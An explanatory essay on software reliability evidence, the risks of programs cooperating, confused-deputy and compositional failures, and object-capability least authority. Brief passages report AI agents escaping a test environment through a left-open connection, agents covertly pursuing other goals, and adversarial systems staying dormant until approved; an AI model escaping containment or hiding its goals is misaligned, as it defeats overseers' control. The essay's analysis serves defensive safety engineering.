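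Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask directly how likely the software is to keep working. Their answer starts from an assessor who knows nothing about the failure rate λ and gives every possible rate the same weight. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ hours without a failure the assessor reduces the weight of each rate by that factor. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over the new weights gives

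P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The chance of 9,000 more is 10%, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a program was made. But very high confidence after a short test must come mostly from that earlier knowledge. In one of their examples, an assessor who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure gives the program an even chance of running a million more without one. The assessor must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

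A developer's past successes help only a little. If a method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all n earlier projects, an assessor who started with no opinion of the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the assessor should still see about an 8% chance that the next one will fail.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment, because simulated demands may be unrealistic and the program that checks the answers may accept wrong ones. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends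 on the system and the available evidence. They added that if they rewrote the paper, they would pay more attention to how confident assessors can be in a claim.

### How a chance of perfection changes the forecast

The formula t₀/(t₀ + t) falls towards zero as t grows, so an assessor who uses it expects every program to fail eventually. This is because the starting assumption spreads probability over all possible failure rates but gives none to a rate of exactly zero. An assessor who thinks the program may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, makes a very different forecast.

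Let θ be the assessor's probability of perfection before testing, and Fₙ the chance that the program would get through n demands if it were imperfect. After n successes,

P(perfect) = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)Fₙ)

Since Fₙ is at most 1, this probability never falls below θ as long as no failure occurs. The chance that the program never fails is at least as high. For example, suppose an assessor gives a program a 10% chance of being perfect and, if it is imperfect, expects it to fail once in 1,000 demands. After 3,000 successes, the probability of perfection rises to 69%.

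That large increase depends on how often the assessor believes an imperfect program would fail. If the assessor believes it would fail only once in a billion demands, it would almost certainly pass the same test, so the probability of perfection would stay at about 10%. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) therefore ask assessors only for the beliefs they can defend. They then rule out clearly unreasonable ways of filling the gaps and use the most pessimistic of the rest.

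Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a formula for the worst case. Suppose the assessor has a probability of perfection but no opinion at all about how often an imperfect program would fail. After 1,000 successes, their formula gives these minimum chances of further success:

| Probability of perfection before testing | Next 1,000 demands | Next billion demands |
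|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |

The record helps a great deal in forecasting the next 1,000 demands. For the next billion, it adds almost nothing to the original belief in perfection, because a program that fails once in ten million demands would probably have produced the same record. Someone who initially gave perfection a 10% chance can forecast a billion successes with at least 10% confidence, while the assessor who started from ignorance can give them only about a one-in-a-million chance.

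A single critical failure proves that the program is imperfect and removes any confidence that depended on its being perfect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares several cautious assessors of software for self-driving cars. One of them loses all confidence after one failure, and no number of later successes can restore it.

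All these calculations also depend on the tests being informative. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a program may have a clean record because the inputs were all easy, or because a fault in the test generator kept it from producing the inputs on which the program fails. For example, if testers run 3,000 deliveries with an address book in which every name is different, they never test what happens when two people are called Kim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that treating tests as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They address this by including doubts about independence in the calculation.

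### When the work changes

A record supports a forecast only if future demands resemble past ones. When conditions change in a way people can measure, some of the old evidence still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor in this example is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because weather and traffic data show fewer difficult situations.

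The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than one summer driving situation in 1,000. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Another 1,000 failure-free situations from the previous winter raise that to at least 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

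Open-ended software makes the comparison much harder. Suppose an assistant has booked thousands of trips, and its record puts its failure rate on such requests below one in 1,000. If 1% of future requests are of kinds nobody has tried, and the assistant might fail on all of them, the overall limit is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

This is 11 times the tested limit. More bookings can reduce the first term, but the total can't fall below 0.01 without evidence about the new requests.

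The assistant's record with earlier kinds of request, when they were new, can supply some evidence about future ones. If it has met 300 new kinds of request and handled the first of each kind safely, the rule of three puts its failure rate on new kinds below 1%, and the overall limit falls to about 0.0011. This answers the objection that past success reveals nothing about new problems, but it depends on future kinds of request being about as hard as past ones. That is doubtful if people give the assistant harder and more consequential work as they come to trust it.

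Attackers deliberately make future demands differ from past ones by looking for the rare inputs that random tests miss. They can also stay inactive until assessors have approved the system, and Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment can exclude such an adversary.

### An unending series of problems

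Because an open-ended system keeps meeting new problems, its risk may differ from one problem to the next. Let p_k be the probability that problem k brings a failure, given that there was none before. The chance of getting through the first n problems is

Sₙ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This holds even if the problems are related, because each p_k is already conditional on the earlier successes. If every p_k is below 1, the system has a positive chance of never failing if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

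The proof starts from the fact that 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), so Sₙ is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival therefore falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the terms after some problem N add up to less than 1. The chance of failing after N is no larger than that remainder, so a system that gets past N has a positive chance of never failing. It has a positive chance of getting past N because no single problem is certain to make it fail.

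Three series that all start with a risk of 0.001 lead to very different results:

| Risk on problem k | Chance of surviving 1,000 problems | A million problems | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36.8% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 0.001/k | 99.3% | 98.6% | Zero |
| 0.001/k² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the second series, the risk per problem tends to zero, but the system is still certain to fail eventually, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. This sum grows so slowly that a system that had attempted a billion problems every second since the Big Bang would still have about a 94% chance of having had no failures. The chance would not fall to 50% until about 10³⁰¹ problems. In the third series, the risks add up to only about 0.0016, and the first problem accounts for most of that.

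Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who starts out ignorant of a program's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor puts the chance of failure in the next hour at 1/(t₀ + 1). These hourly chances fall towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so the assessor remains certain that the program will eventually fail. The sum becomes finite if the assessor initially gives some probability to the program being perfect.

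To achieve the third series by testing alone, engineers would need many more trials for each successive problem. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk on problem k is below 0.001/k² takes about 3,000k² trials without a failure. That is 300,000 for the tenth problem and three billion for the thousandth. If they run only 3,000 trials for every problem, they can show only that each risk is below about 0.001, as in the first series.

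### Systems that modify themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this reasoning to AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own code. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing their paper, explains that the aim is to avoid a significant new chance of catastrophe with each modification, not to achieve "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". Even a one-in-a-million risk per modification would make failure almost certain within a billion modifications.

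The post concludes that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to how the system interprets its goals. Mathematical proof is more promising because its main risk, that the axioms are wrong, does not build up with each change as the risk from testing does. This risk is the same for a thousand proofs from the same axioms as it is for one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is mainly about an obstacle to this plan, which is related to Gödel's theorem. A system that accepts only successors it can prove trustworthy can't prove that its own method of proof is trustworthy, so it has trouble approving a successor that uses the same method. They found partial ways around the obstacle for systems that reason by strict logic, but left the central problem open for systems that reason with probabilities.

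The argument against testing is strongest if each modification carries a fresh risk, but failures may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's method of modifying itself is sound and never fails, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and each modification has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The system then has a 90% chance of never failing, however many modifications it makes. The risk of the next modification starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls to about 1 in 180,000 after 3,000 successes, because a flawed method would probably have failed by then. The record helps here only because the method might be perfect and the modifications stay comparable.

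*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) adds a second condition, that the system must also keep improving. A gate that rejects every modification is perfectly safe but useless, because the system never improves. Scrivens therefore requires the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe modification to add up to a finite number, and its chances of accepting a safe one to add up to infinity.

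He proves that a gate can't meet both conditions if it sorts modifications by appearance, safe and unsafe ones can look alike, and its error rate falls as quickly as 1/k² or a similar power. To make so few errors, it has to reject nearly everything. In one of his examples, which runs for a million steps, the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe modification add up to 1. If it were offered a safe modification at every step, it would accept at most about 87 on average, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that checks proofs. The result has exceptions for error rates that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum. Its basic version also assumes that the mix of proposed modifications stays the same, which is unlikely in a system that keeps changing.

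*SGM* (2025) reaches a similar limit for a system that adopts modifications after statistical tests. If the permitted error probabilities have a finite sum and each new test can supply only limited evidence, the system will accept only finitely many modifications. Larger tests, or evidence that validly covers several modifications at once, can avoid this limit.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum condition assumes that the first failure is final, which fits catastrophes better than ordinary faults. If people can repair the damage and learn from it, a system may fail infinitely often and still be worth using. Real systems also have finite lives, and over any realistic lifetime the series 0.001/k is almost as good as a perfect record.

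The condition also leaves out the size of the harm, and a falling probability of failure is not enough if the stakes rise quickly. Suppose the probability of failure on problem k is 0.001/k², and the harm from a failure grows in proportion to k because people trust the system with larger tasks. The system still has a 99.8% chance of never failing, but each problem adds about 0.001/k to the expected harm, and the sum of these amounts is infinite.

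The main difficulty is that nobody can measure p_k for problems nobody has thought of. A clean record can't show whether the later terms will fall like 1/k² or stop falling, since both are compatible with any finite number of successes. Engineers can justify the claim that the sum is finite only with an argument that covers every future problem, such as a proof that each action must pass through a sound monitor. Such a proof covers only the failures the monitor can recognise.

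## Why cooperation between programs carries risk

Some harms that a monitor fails to recognise arise because programs work together. Duettmann and colleagues hold that any cooperation carries some of this risk. An isolated program can't damage anything outside itself, but it can't help anyone either. Every useful request opens a channel through a boundary, and harm can pass through that channel too. For example, a weather forecast is useless until somebody reads it, and a wrong forecast can then send a ship into a storm.

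People who isolate a program therefore usually leave it some connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 got out through such a connection.

### Necessary and unnecessary risk

Duettmann and colleagues distinguish necessary risks, which come with the help itself, from unnecessary ones, which could be avoided while still getting the help. Someone who gives a courier a parcel has to accept that the courier may lose it, which is a necessary risk. If the sender also hands over the house keys so that the courier can fetch the parcel from the hall, the added risk of burglary is unnecessary, because the sender could have handed the parcel over at the door.

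The unnecessary part of the risk can be much larger than the necessary part. Suppose couriers lose one parcel in 200 and the parcel is worth €50, so the expected loss is €0.25. If handing over the house keys adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody steals €20,000 worth of goods, the expected loss rises by €2.

On most computers, a sorting routine normally runs with every permission of the person who started it. A fault in the routine could therefore delete all of that person's files, even though it needs access only to the list it sorts. The remedy is least authority, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs.

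How much risk cooperation requires depends partly on the methods available. A program that needs a list sorted can give another program a copy and keep the original, so a faulty sort never destroys the data. The other program could still leak secrets in the list or return it in the wrong order. The necessary risk is therefore what remains after people have used every safer way they know of getting the same help, and it can shrink when they find a better one.

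### Delegating to someone who knows more

Some risk remains even if the courier gets nothing but the parcel. *The Elements of Decision Alignment* (Miller and Tulloh, 2016) connects this risk with the reason for delegating at all, which is that the other party knows things the requester doesn't. The argument combines two ideas from economics.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner can't gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it concerns particular times and places and only the people on the spot have it. Tulloh and Miller, in *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2006), compare everyday institutions such as shops and standard contracts with the boundaries between parts of a program. Both let people use knowledge they don't have. When someone sends a parcel, for example, the sender knows why it matters (it is a present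 for Dad), the courier knows how to get it there, and they share only the request to take it to an address. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) writes of such boundaries that "we specify what we want but not how to do it".

The other idea is the principal-agent problem. A principal makes a request and an agent carries it out. When choosing an agent, the principal may be unable to tell a careful one from a careless one. Economists call the result adverse selection, as when careless couriers offer the lowest prices and get the business. The principal may also be unable to see what the agent does once chosen, which leads to moral hazard, as when an unwatched courier takes less care.

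Outside computer security, programmers usually assume that a program's faults are accidental. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that agents have interests of their own, and this may also be true of AI agents, even though they are programs. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economic theory of principals and agents to AI agents that delegate to one another, including agents that covertly pursue other goals. It calls the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does agency loss.

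Unlike the sender of a parcel, a principal who delegates to a program can read every line of its code, if they have it, but they may still miss flaws. In slides for a talk with the same title as their paper, Miller and Tulloh (2017) describe an experiment from Ka-Ping Yee's 2007 dissertation on voting machines. Yee wanted code so simple that even a programmer who wished to rig an election would find it hard to hide anything. The program had about 400 lines in a simple language, with a written reason for each line. Expert reviewers searched a version with three deliberate bugs, and none found all three.

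Miller and Tulloh recommend combining weak checks that fail in different ways, such as code review and testing. A reviewer can easily miss a loop that runs one time too many, but a test on an empty list exposes it. Almost any test will miss an instruction that misbehaves only when some value equals 72,374,928, though the instruction looks odd to a reviewer. A malicious programmer can get past either check fairly easily, but getting past both is harder.

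### When the requester can check the result

The argument from divided knowledge has a gap, because a principal who can't do what the agent does may still be able to judge the result. For example, a diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook.

Sorting a million names, for example, takes roughly 20 million comparisons, while checking that each name belongs after the one before it takes 999,999. That check alone isn't enough, because a list that repeats one name a million times would pass. If the sorting routine also returns each name's position in the original list, the caller can confirm in one more pass that the names match and that every position appears exactly once. The caller then knows the result is right, regardless of who wrote the routine or how it works.

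The same holds for formal proofs. Kang and Kim contrast them with estimates of real probabilities, such as a patient's chance of recovery. Definitions alone don't determine the correct estimate, so no proof checker can verify that an estimate is true.

A correct result also doesn't exclude side effects. The sorting routine could return a perfect list and send a copy of it to a stranger. For lists and proofs, the caller can handle both dangers by running the program in isolation, letting out only the result and checking it before use. What remains is mainly the chance of getting no answer, and of faults in the checker or the isolation. For other requests, more stays hidden:

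| Request | What the requester can check cheaply | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | That the list is complete and in order | Copies sent elsewhere |
| Prove a stated theorem | Every step of the proof | Other uses of the computer |
| Deliver a letter | That it arrived | Whether anyone read it on the way |
| Search a program for vulnerabilities | Each vulnerability found | The vulnerabilities missed |
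| Recommend a treatment | That the dose is within the usual range | Whether another treatment would have worked better |

The argument still holds where judging a result takes much the same knowledge as producing it, or where the result doesn't show the harm. The American Interest's *principled agents* (2013) observes that people don't try to measure the output of doctors or software engineers precisely, because nobody can measure the quality of such complex services. They rely largely on professional standards that the doctors and engineers have internalized. An ordinary program has no such standards, so a user who can't check its work has to trust the people who wrote it.

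Requests to an open-ended assistant often combine parts that are easy to check with parts that are hard to check. If an assistant settles an estate, the heirs can check its arithmetic, but they may never learn that it overlooked a bank account. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises the paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which predicts that as machines take over most work, people's control over the economy will depend on how they use their ability to monitor and verify. This would make it valuable to rephrase requests so that the answers are easy to check, for example by asking for a list of every account with the bank's confirmation that it is closed. The list would still omit any account the assistant never found.

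### The confused deputy

An agent can cause harm by doing its job badly or dishonestly, but a program can also cause harm while doing exactly what its programmers intended, because of how it interacts with other programs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, true except for inessential details, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

1. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. It was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
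2. Tymshare's programmers later made the compiler collect statistics about its use in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change the billing records.
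5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the code for writing the debugging output was not to blame, because it was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when they granted the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

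The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse all requests to write in SYSX, because some users may have been entitled to write there. It could have refused to write to BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. A licence covering only STAT would have protected the billing records and removed much unnecessary risk, since the compiler never needed the rest of the directory. But a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT.

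Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler acted for two parties, with permissions from both, and could not indicate which permission it was using for which file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two sets of permissions, but some programs needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors". Every change to the rules either added a permission that made some secure program insecure or added a restriction that broke a legitimate one. Hardy preferred to let the customer hand over the file and the permission to write to it as one thing, so that the compiler would use the customer's authority for the customer's file.

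### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts a similar danger in general terms. Let a be the ability to read private files, b the ability to send data over the internet, and f a forbidden result, in this case a leak. One rule connects them:

a and b → f

A program that has only a and a program that has only b can't cause the leak separately, but they can cause it together. Both programs will therefore pass if each is tested on its own.

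Cosimo Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, grants that the effect is not new. Security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions. But he concludes that systems built from separately checked parts have no formal guarantee of safety, and that better parts can't change this. That is true if the checks test only whether each part is dangerous alone. A stricter check can avoid the problem. If designers admit only parts without internet access, no combination of them will satisfy the rule, but the designers also lose every useful program that needs the internet.

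Designers can instead check the whole combination. Spera's fast method starts with the set of abilities the parts have, applies every rule whose conditions the set meets, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the final set does not include f, the combination is safe under those rules. The method can find only dangers that follow from written rules, and a new kind of task may need a new rule.

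Risky combinations are fairly common in practice. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 add-ons for AI assistants and compared their abilities with ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data out. 651 of the add-ons passed when checked alone, which gives 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the pairs. A person audited 200 of the flagged cases, and the results suggest that only about 18% of the warnings were justified. On one further assumption, about 4% of all the pairs, or some 8,600, carry a genuine risk.

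These are opportunities for harm, identified on the assumption that the assistant can use all its add-ons together, with no isolation between them. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, an AI model carried out a harmful request most often when it had no add-ons installed. The combination of add-ons determined what harm the assistant could do, but whether it did that harm depended mostly on the model.

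Checking every pair would still miss some dangers. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examines updates to the software that surrounds an AI model and supplies its tools. It tests all eight combinations of each set of three updates, from none to all three, and finds sets in which only the full combination causes a safety violation. Wang and colleagues' 651 add-ons form about 46 million sets of three, more than 200 times the number of pairs, and one more add-on would create another 211,575.

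### Accidents in which nothing failed

Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist, has long argued that engineers pay too much attention to parts that break. The trade magazine *Control* quotes her as saying that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed", because the problems are in a system's design and in how its components interact. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* call these component interaction accidents, and say they happen because systems are too complex for anyone to anticipate every interaction.

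NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander to this kind of failure in December 1999. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software was to shut down the descent engines as soon as a sensor signalled a landing. But the legs unfolded high above the surface, and the jolt could produce a brief false signal, which the software stored. When the software began to act on landing signals, about 40 metres up, it would have switched off the engines at once, and the lander would have fallen the rest of the way.

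The lander's legs unfolded as they should, and the sensors behaved normally, since sensors on moving parts often give brief false signals. The software met its written requirements, which did not tell it to discard signals from before the landing. A test of the whole system might have revealed the problem, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. The explanation is not certain because the lander sent no data during its descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found compelling evidence for an early engine shutdown but could not rule out other causes.

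It is fair to say that the people who wrote the requirements failed, and Leveson herself traces most software accidents to requirements. But she argues that more reliable parts would not have helped, because software that followed the same requirements more dependably would still have shut down the engines. She proposes treating safety as a problem of control. For the lander, engineers would have started from the constraint that the engines must keep running until touchdown, then asked what every component had to do to maintain it.

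### Whether good organisations can prevent such accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents of this kind however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A file-delivery program that sends each file immediately is tightly coupled to its address book, whereas a five-minute delay would give the user a chance to notice that the file is going to the wrong Kim.

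Perrow thought that no organisation can be good at handling both surprises and fast-moving trouble, because the two make contradictory demands. People on the spot need to use their own judgement to deal with surprises, while fast-moving trouble requires drilled responses under central control.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They found that crews on American aircraft carriers do switch between central and local control. Routine work follows a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing, and in an emergency the people who know most about the problem take charge. Constant training, overlapping checks and praise for people who report their own mistakes all help.

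Their studies show that Perrow's contradiction isn't absolute, but he could still be right about accidents. He claimed that they were inevitable, not that they were frequent, and a few good years at a few organisations can't rule out a rare disaster. This also makes his thesis hard to test, since almost any record is compatible with it.

Leveson thinks that Perrow was too pessimistic and that the Berkeley researchers oversimplified the problem. Engineers can often change the system itself by removing a hazard, cutting unnecessary connections, or slowing a process down so that people can step in. They can also give cables different connectors to prevent wrong connections, the kind of measure that might have saved the lander's test. Backup components help much less against interaction accidents, because a second copy of the lander's software would have done the same thing.

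Aircraft carriers give only limited reason for optimism about open-ended software, because their crews practise the same launches and landings thousands of times, whereas an assistant may connect two programs that nobody has connected before. Leveson's measures depend less on practice, and some of them work even against accidents that nobody has foreseen. For example, a five-minute delay before sending gives the user time to catch a wrong address, a wrong file or a mistake that nobody has made before, if the user is paying attention.

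## Limiting authority at every level of a system

Limiting what a program can reach, like adding a delay before sending, works even against faults nobody has foreseen. A game that can only draw in its own window and save its own scores can't delete the user's photographs, whatever is wrong with its code. Duettmann and colleagues base the positive half of their claim on this idea of least authority, which they apply to each program and to the parts inside it. The method comes from *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) and from Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), in which he looks for ways to let programs cooperate while minimising the hazards of "destructive interference".

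### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and colleagues use the card game Solitaire to show how much unnecessary authority ordinary programs have. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, respond to the mouse and keyboard, and save the score. On an ordinary computer of the time, it could also read the user's email and delete any file the user could delete.

The alternatives were poor. A user could run the game as an applet, a program with almost no access to the computer, but then it couldn't save the score. A sandbox could give the game a fixed list of permissions, but somebody had to write the list before knowing what the user would want to do. A system could also ask the user to approve each extra permission, but the repeated questions made it tiresome to use.

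Miller and colleagues found a better approach in two commands of the Unix operating system. Both copy the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The difference is that the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, gives cp two file names as plain text. The cp program then has to find and open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. Even the least authority that lets cp do its job therefore covers all the user's files.

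With cat, the shell opens one file for reading and another for writing, then passes both open files to the program, which needs no other access. Unix runs both cat and cp with all the user's authority. A safer system could limit cat to those two open files and the command would still work, but the same limit would make the cp command fail.

Nobody can decide in advance which permissions open-ended software will need for an unforeseen task. The example addresses part of this difficulty. Whoever makes a request has to indicate the file anyway, and can grant permission for that file and no other in the same act. Miller and colleagues connect this with Hayek's argument about central planning. No administrator knows the duties of every part of a large system well enough to list the right permissions for all of them, but whoever makes a request knows at least what it is for.

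### Object capabilities

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. The open files that cat receives work in much the same way. Chisnall (2025) compares capabilities with the administrator account on traditional Unix, whose programs can carry out privileged operations deliberately or by accident. In a capability system, such a program would hold separate tokens for specific actions and have to specify which one it was using. A compiler that did this could have avoided overwriting Tymshare's billing records.

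Programmers use the word "object" for a small unit of a program that keeps its own data and responds to requests. Miller and colleagues list the only four ways in which an object B can come to have a reference to an object C:

- **Introduction:** an object A that has references to both B and C sends B a copy of its reference to C.
- **Parenthood:** B creates C.
- **Endowment:** A creates B and gives it a reference to C that A already has.
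- **Initial conditions:** B had the reference when the system started.

They sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose a system's objects fall into two groups with no references between them. Only an object with references into both groups could introduce them, and there isn't one. A new object starts with only what its creator gives it, so it joins its creator's group. The two groups therefore stay disconnected forever, whatever their code does. If exactly one object has references into both groups, a reviewer checking whether they will stay disconnected needs to study only that object.

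This reasoning provides a conservative check for whether a program will ever get access to a given file, a question that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved undecidable in general. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that if no chain of references connects the program to the file, the answer is a reliable "no", and otherwise it is "maybe".

Miller and Shapiro also stress the difference between permission and authority. Suppose a program called Alice has permission to read a password file and another called Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob still has the authority to learn what is in the file. A designer who limits only direct permissions can easily miss this route.

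The rules hold only if the language or the hardware enforces them. A C++ program can forge a reference by converting an ordinary number into one. Java lets objects that hold no references to each other communicate through shared variables. Miller's language E forbids both, and the seL4 kernel enforces similar rules between whole programs.

### The attack surface as a table

Security specialists often describe access with a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each person or program, a column for each resource, and a filled cell wherever that person or program can affect that resource. Miller and colleagues imagine scaling each row's height to the chance that an attacker subverts that program, and each column's width to the damage an attacker could do to that resource. The filled area is then the attack surface.

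They give no figures, because the necessary knowledge is "largely inaccessible", but an invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a home computer holds an email account, work files and family photographs, and an attacker could do €5,000 of damage to the email account, €10,000 to the work files and €5,000 to the photographs. At first, every program can reach all three. After each program's access is limited, the game can reach only its scores, the mail program only the email account, and the spreadsheet program only one open file worth €1,000.

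| Program | Chance of subversion per year | Possible damage before | Risk before | Possible damage after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 4% | €20,000 | €800 | €0 | €0 |
| Mail program | 4% | €20,000 | €800 | €5,000 | €200 |
| Spreadsheet program | 2% | €20,000 | €400 | €1,000 | €20 |
| Operating system | 0.5% | €20,000 | €100 | €20,000 | €100 |
| Total | | | €2,100 | | €320 |

The risk falls by 85%, although every program is as easy to subvert as before. Code reviews and tests instead lower the chance that a program is subverted. If they halved that chance for the mail program, its risk would fall from €200 to €100. The operating system's row doesn't change, because it controls every other program's access and so needs access to everything. Its share of the total risk rises from 5% to 31%.

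The total somewhat overstates the expected loss because it counts the same photographs once for every program that could destroy them if subverted. More seriously, adding up cells hides dangerous combinations, such as one program that can read private files and another that can send data out.

The table also has no column for a resource that nobody thought to list. Least authority still gives some protection there, because a program gets access only to what its task needs. If the computer also holds the only copy of an unpublished novel that nobody considered, the game can't access that either. A list of forbidden actions would protect the novel only if someone had thought to include actions that affect it.

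### People, applications, modules and objects

Organisations practised least authority long before they had computers. In Miller and colleagues' running example, an employee, Alan, can access his own files and those that his colleague Barb has chosen to share. An attacker who tricks Alan into revealing his password gets only what Alan could access.

Conventional operating systems support this division between people but not between the programs each person runs. When Barb opens a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet program gets all her authority, and so do any macros, which are small programs stored in the document. An attacker who gets control of either can delete all her files, even if the operating system works as designed and its administrator has done nothing wrong. Their colleague Doug uses a desktop that applies the rule to programs as well, so his spreadsheet program can change only the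 file he has opened.

The mail program shows why the rule of limiting authority should also apply inside an application. Miller and colleagues call it the worst case among the programs people regularly use, because it needs a network connection, the address book and the user's encryption keys, which are a dangerous combination. Its programmers probably took much of the code from elsewhere. A carefully written start-up module gives each module only its own share of this access. The encryption module then gets the keys but can't send anything to the user's contacts.

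At the smallest scale, the modules consist of objects, which can use only the references they have received. Programmers have to pass these references deliberately and avoid shared variables. Miller and colleagues regard this as an extreme form of ordinary good practice, and report that several programmers who learned it kept to it even where security didn't matter. This is encouraging, but programmers who make the effort to learn it are probably not typical.

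Two things limit the method at every level. The first is the trusted computing base, the part whose failure can compromise everything else. For the organisation this includes the operating system's kernel and the administrators, for Doug's applications it is the desktop, and for the mail program it is the start-up module. The second is old software. Doug's desktop can restrict the spreadsheet program as a whole, but it can't make that program restrict its own parts, so a serious enough fault in the square root function can still overwrite the open spreadsheet.

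### The fractal picture and its floor

Miller and colleagues argue that reductions at the four levels multiply. Duettmann and colleagues illustrate this with a square divided into nine equal squares. They remove the middle one, then treat each of the remaining eight in the same way, and so on at ever smaller scales. Each level leaves 8/9 of the area, so after k levels the remaining share is

(8/9)ᵏ

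Each level removes 1/9 of the remaining area, a fraction that comes from the drawing and is not an estimate. At that rate, 62% of the area remains after four levels, and it takes 40 levels to get below 1%. If each level removed half of the remaining area, four levels would leave about 6%.

Duettmann and colleagues concede that even in their best case, the area in the drawing does not tend to zero, because some boxes stay solid, including old programs that nobody can divide further. If every box could be divided, adding levels would shrink the area toward zero, which would seem to be a way of approaching perfect safety.

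A small extension of the picture shows how much this matters. At each level, let r be the share of the area that designers remove, and s the share that stays solid for good. The rest, q = 1 − r − s, goes on to the next level. After k levels, the remaining area is

s(1 + q + q² + … + qᵏ⁻¹) + qᵏ

As k grows, the last term vanishes and the sum tends to s/(1 − q), which is

s / (r + s)

With r = 1/2 and s = 1/10, the limit is 1/6:

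| Levels | Remaining area if nothing stays solid | Remaining area if a tenth stays solid at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 22% |
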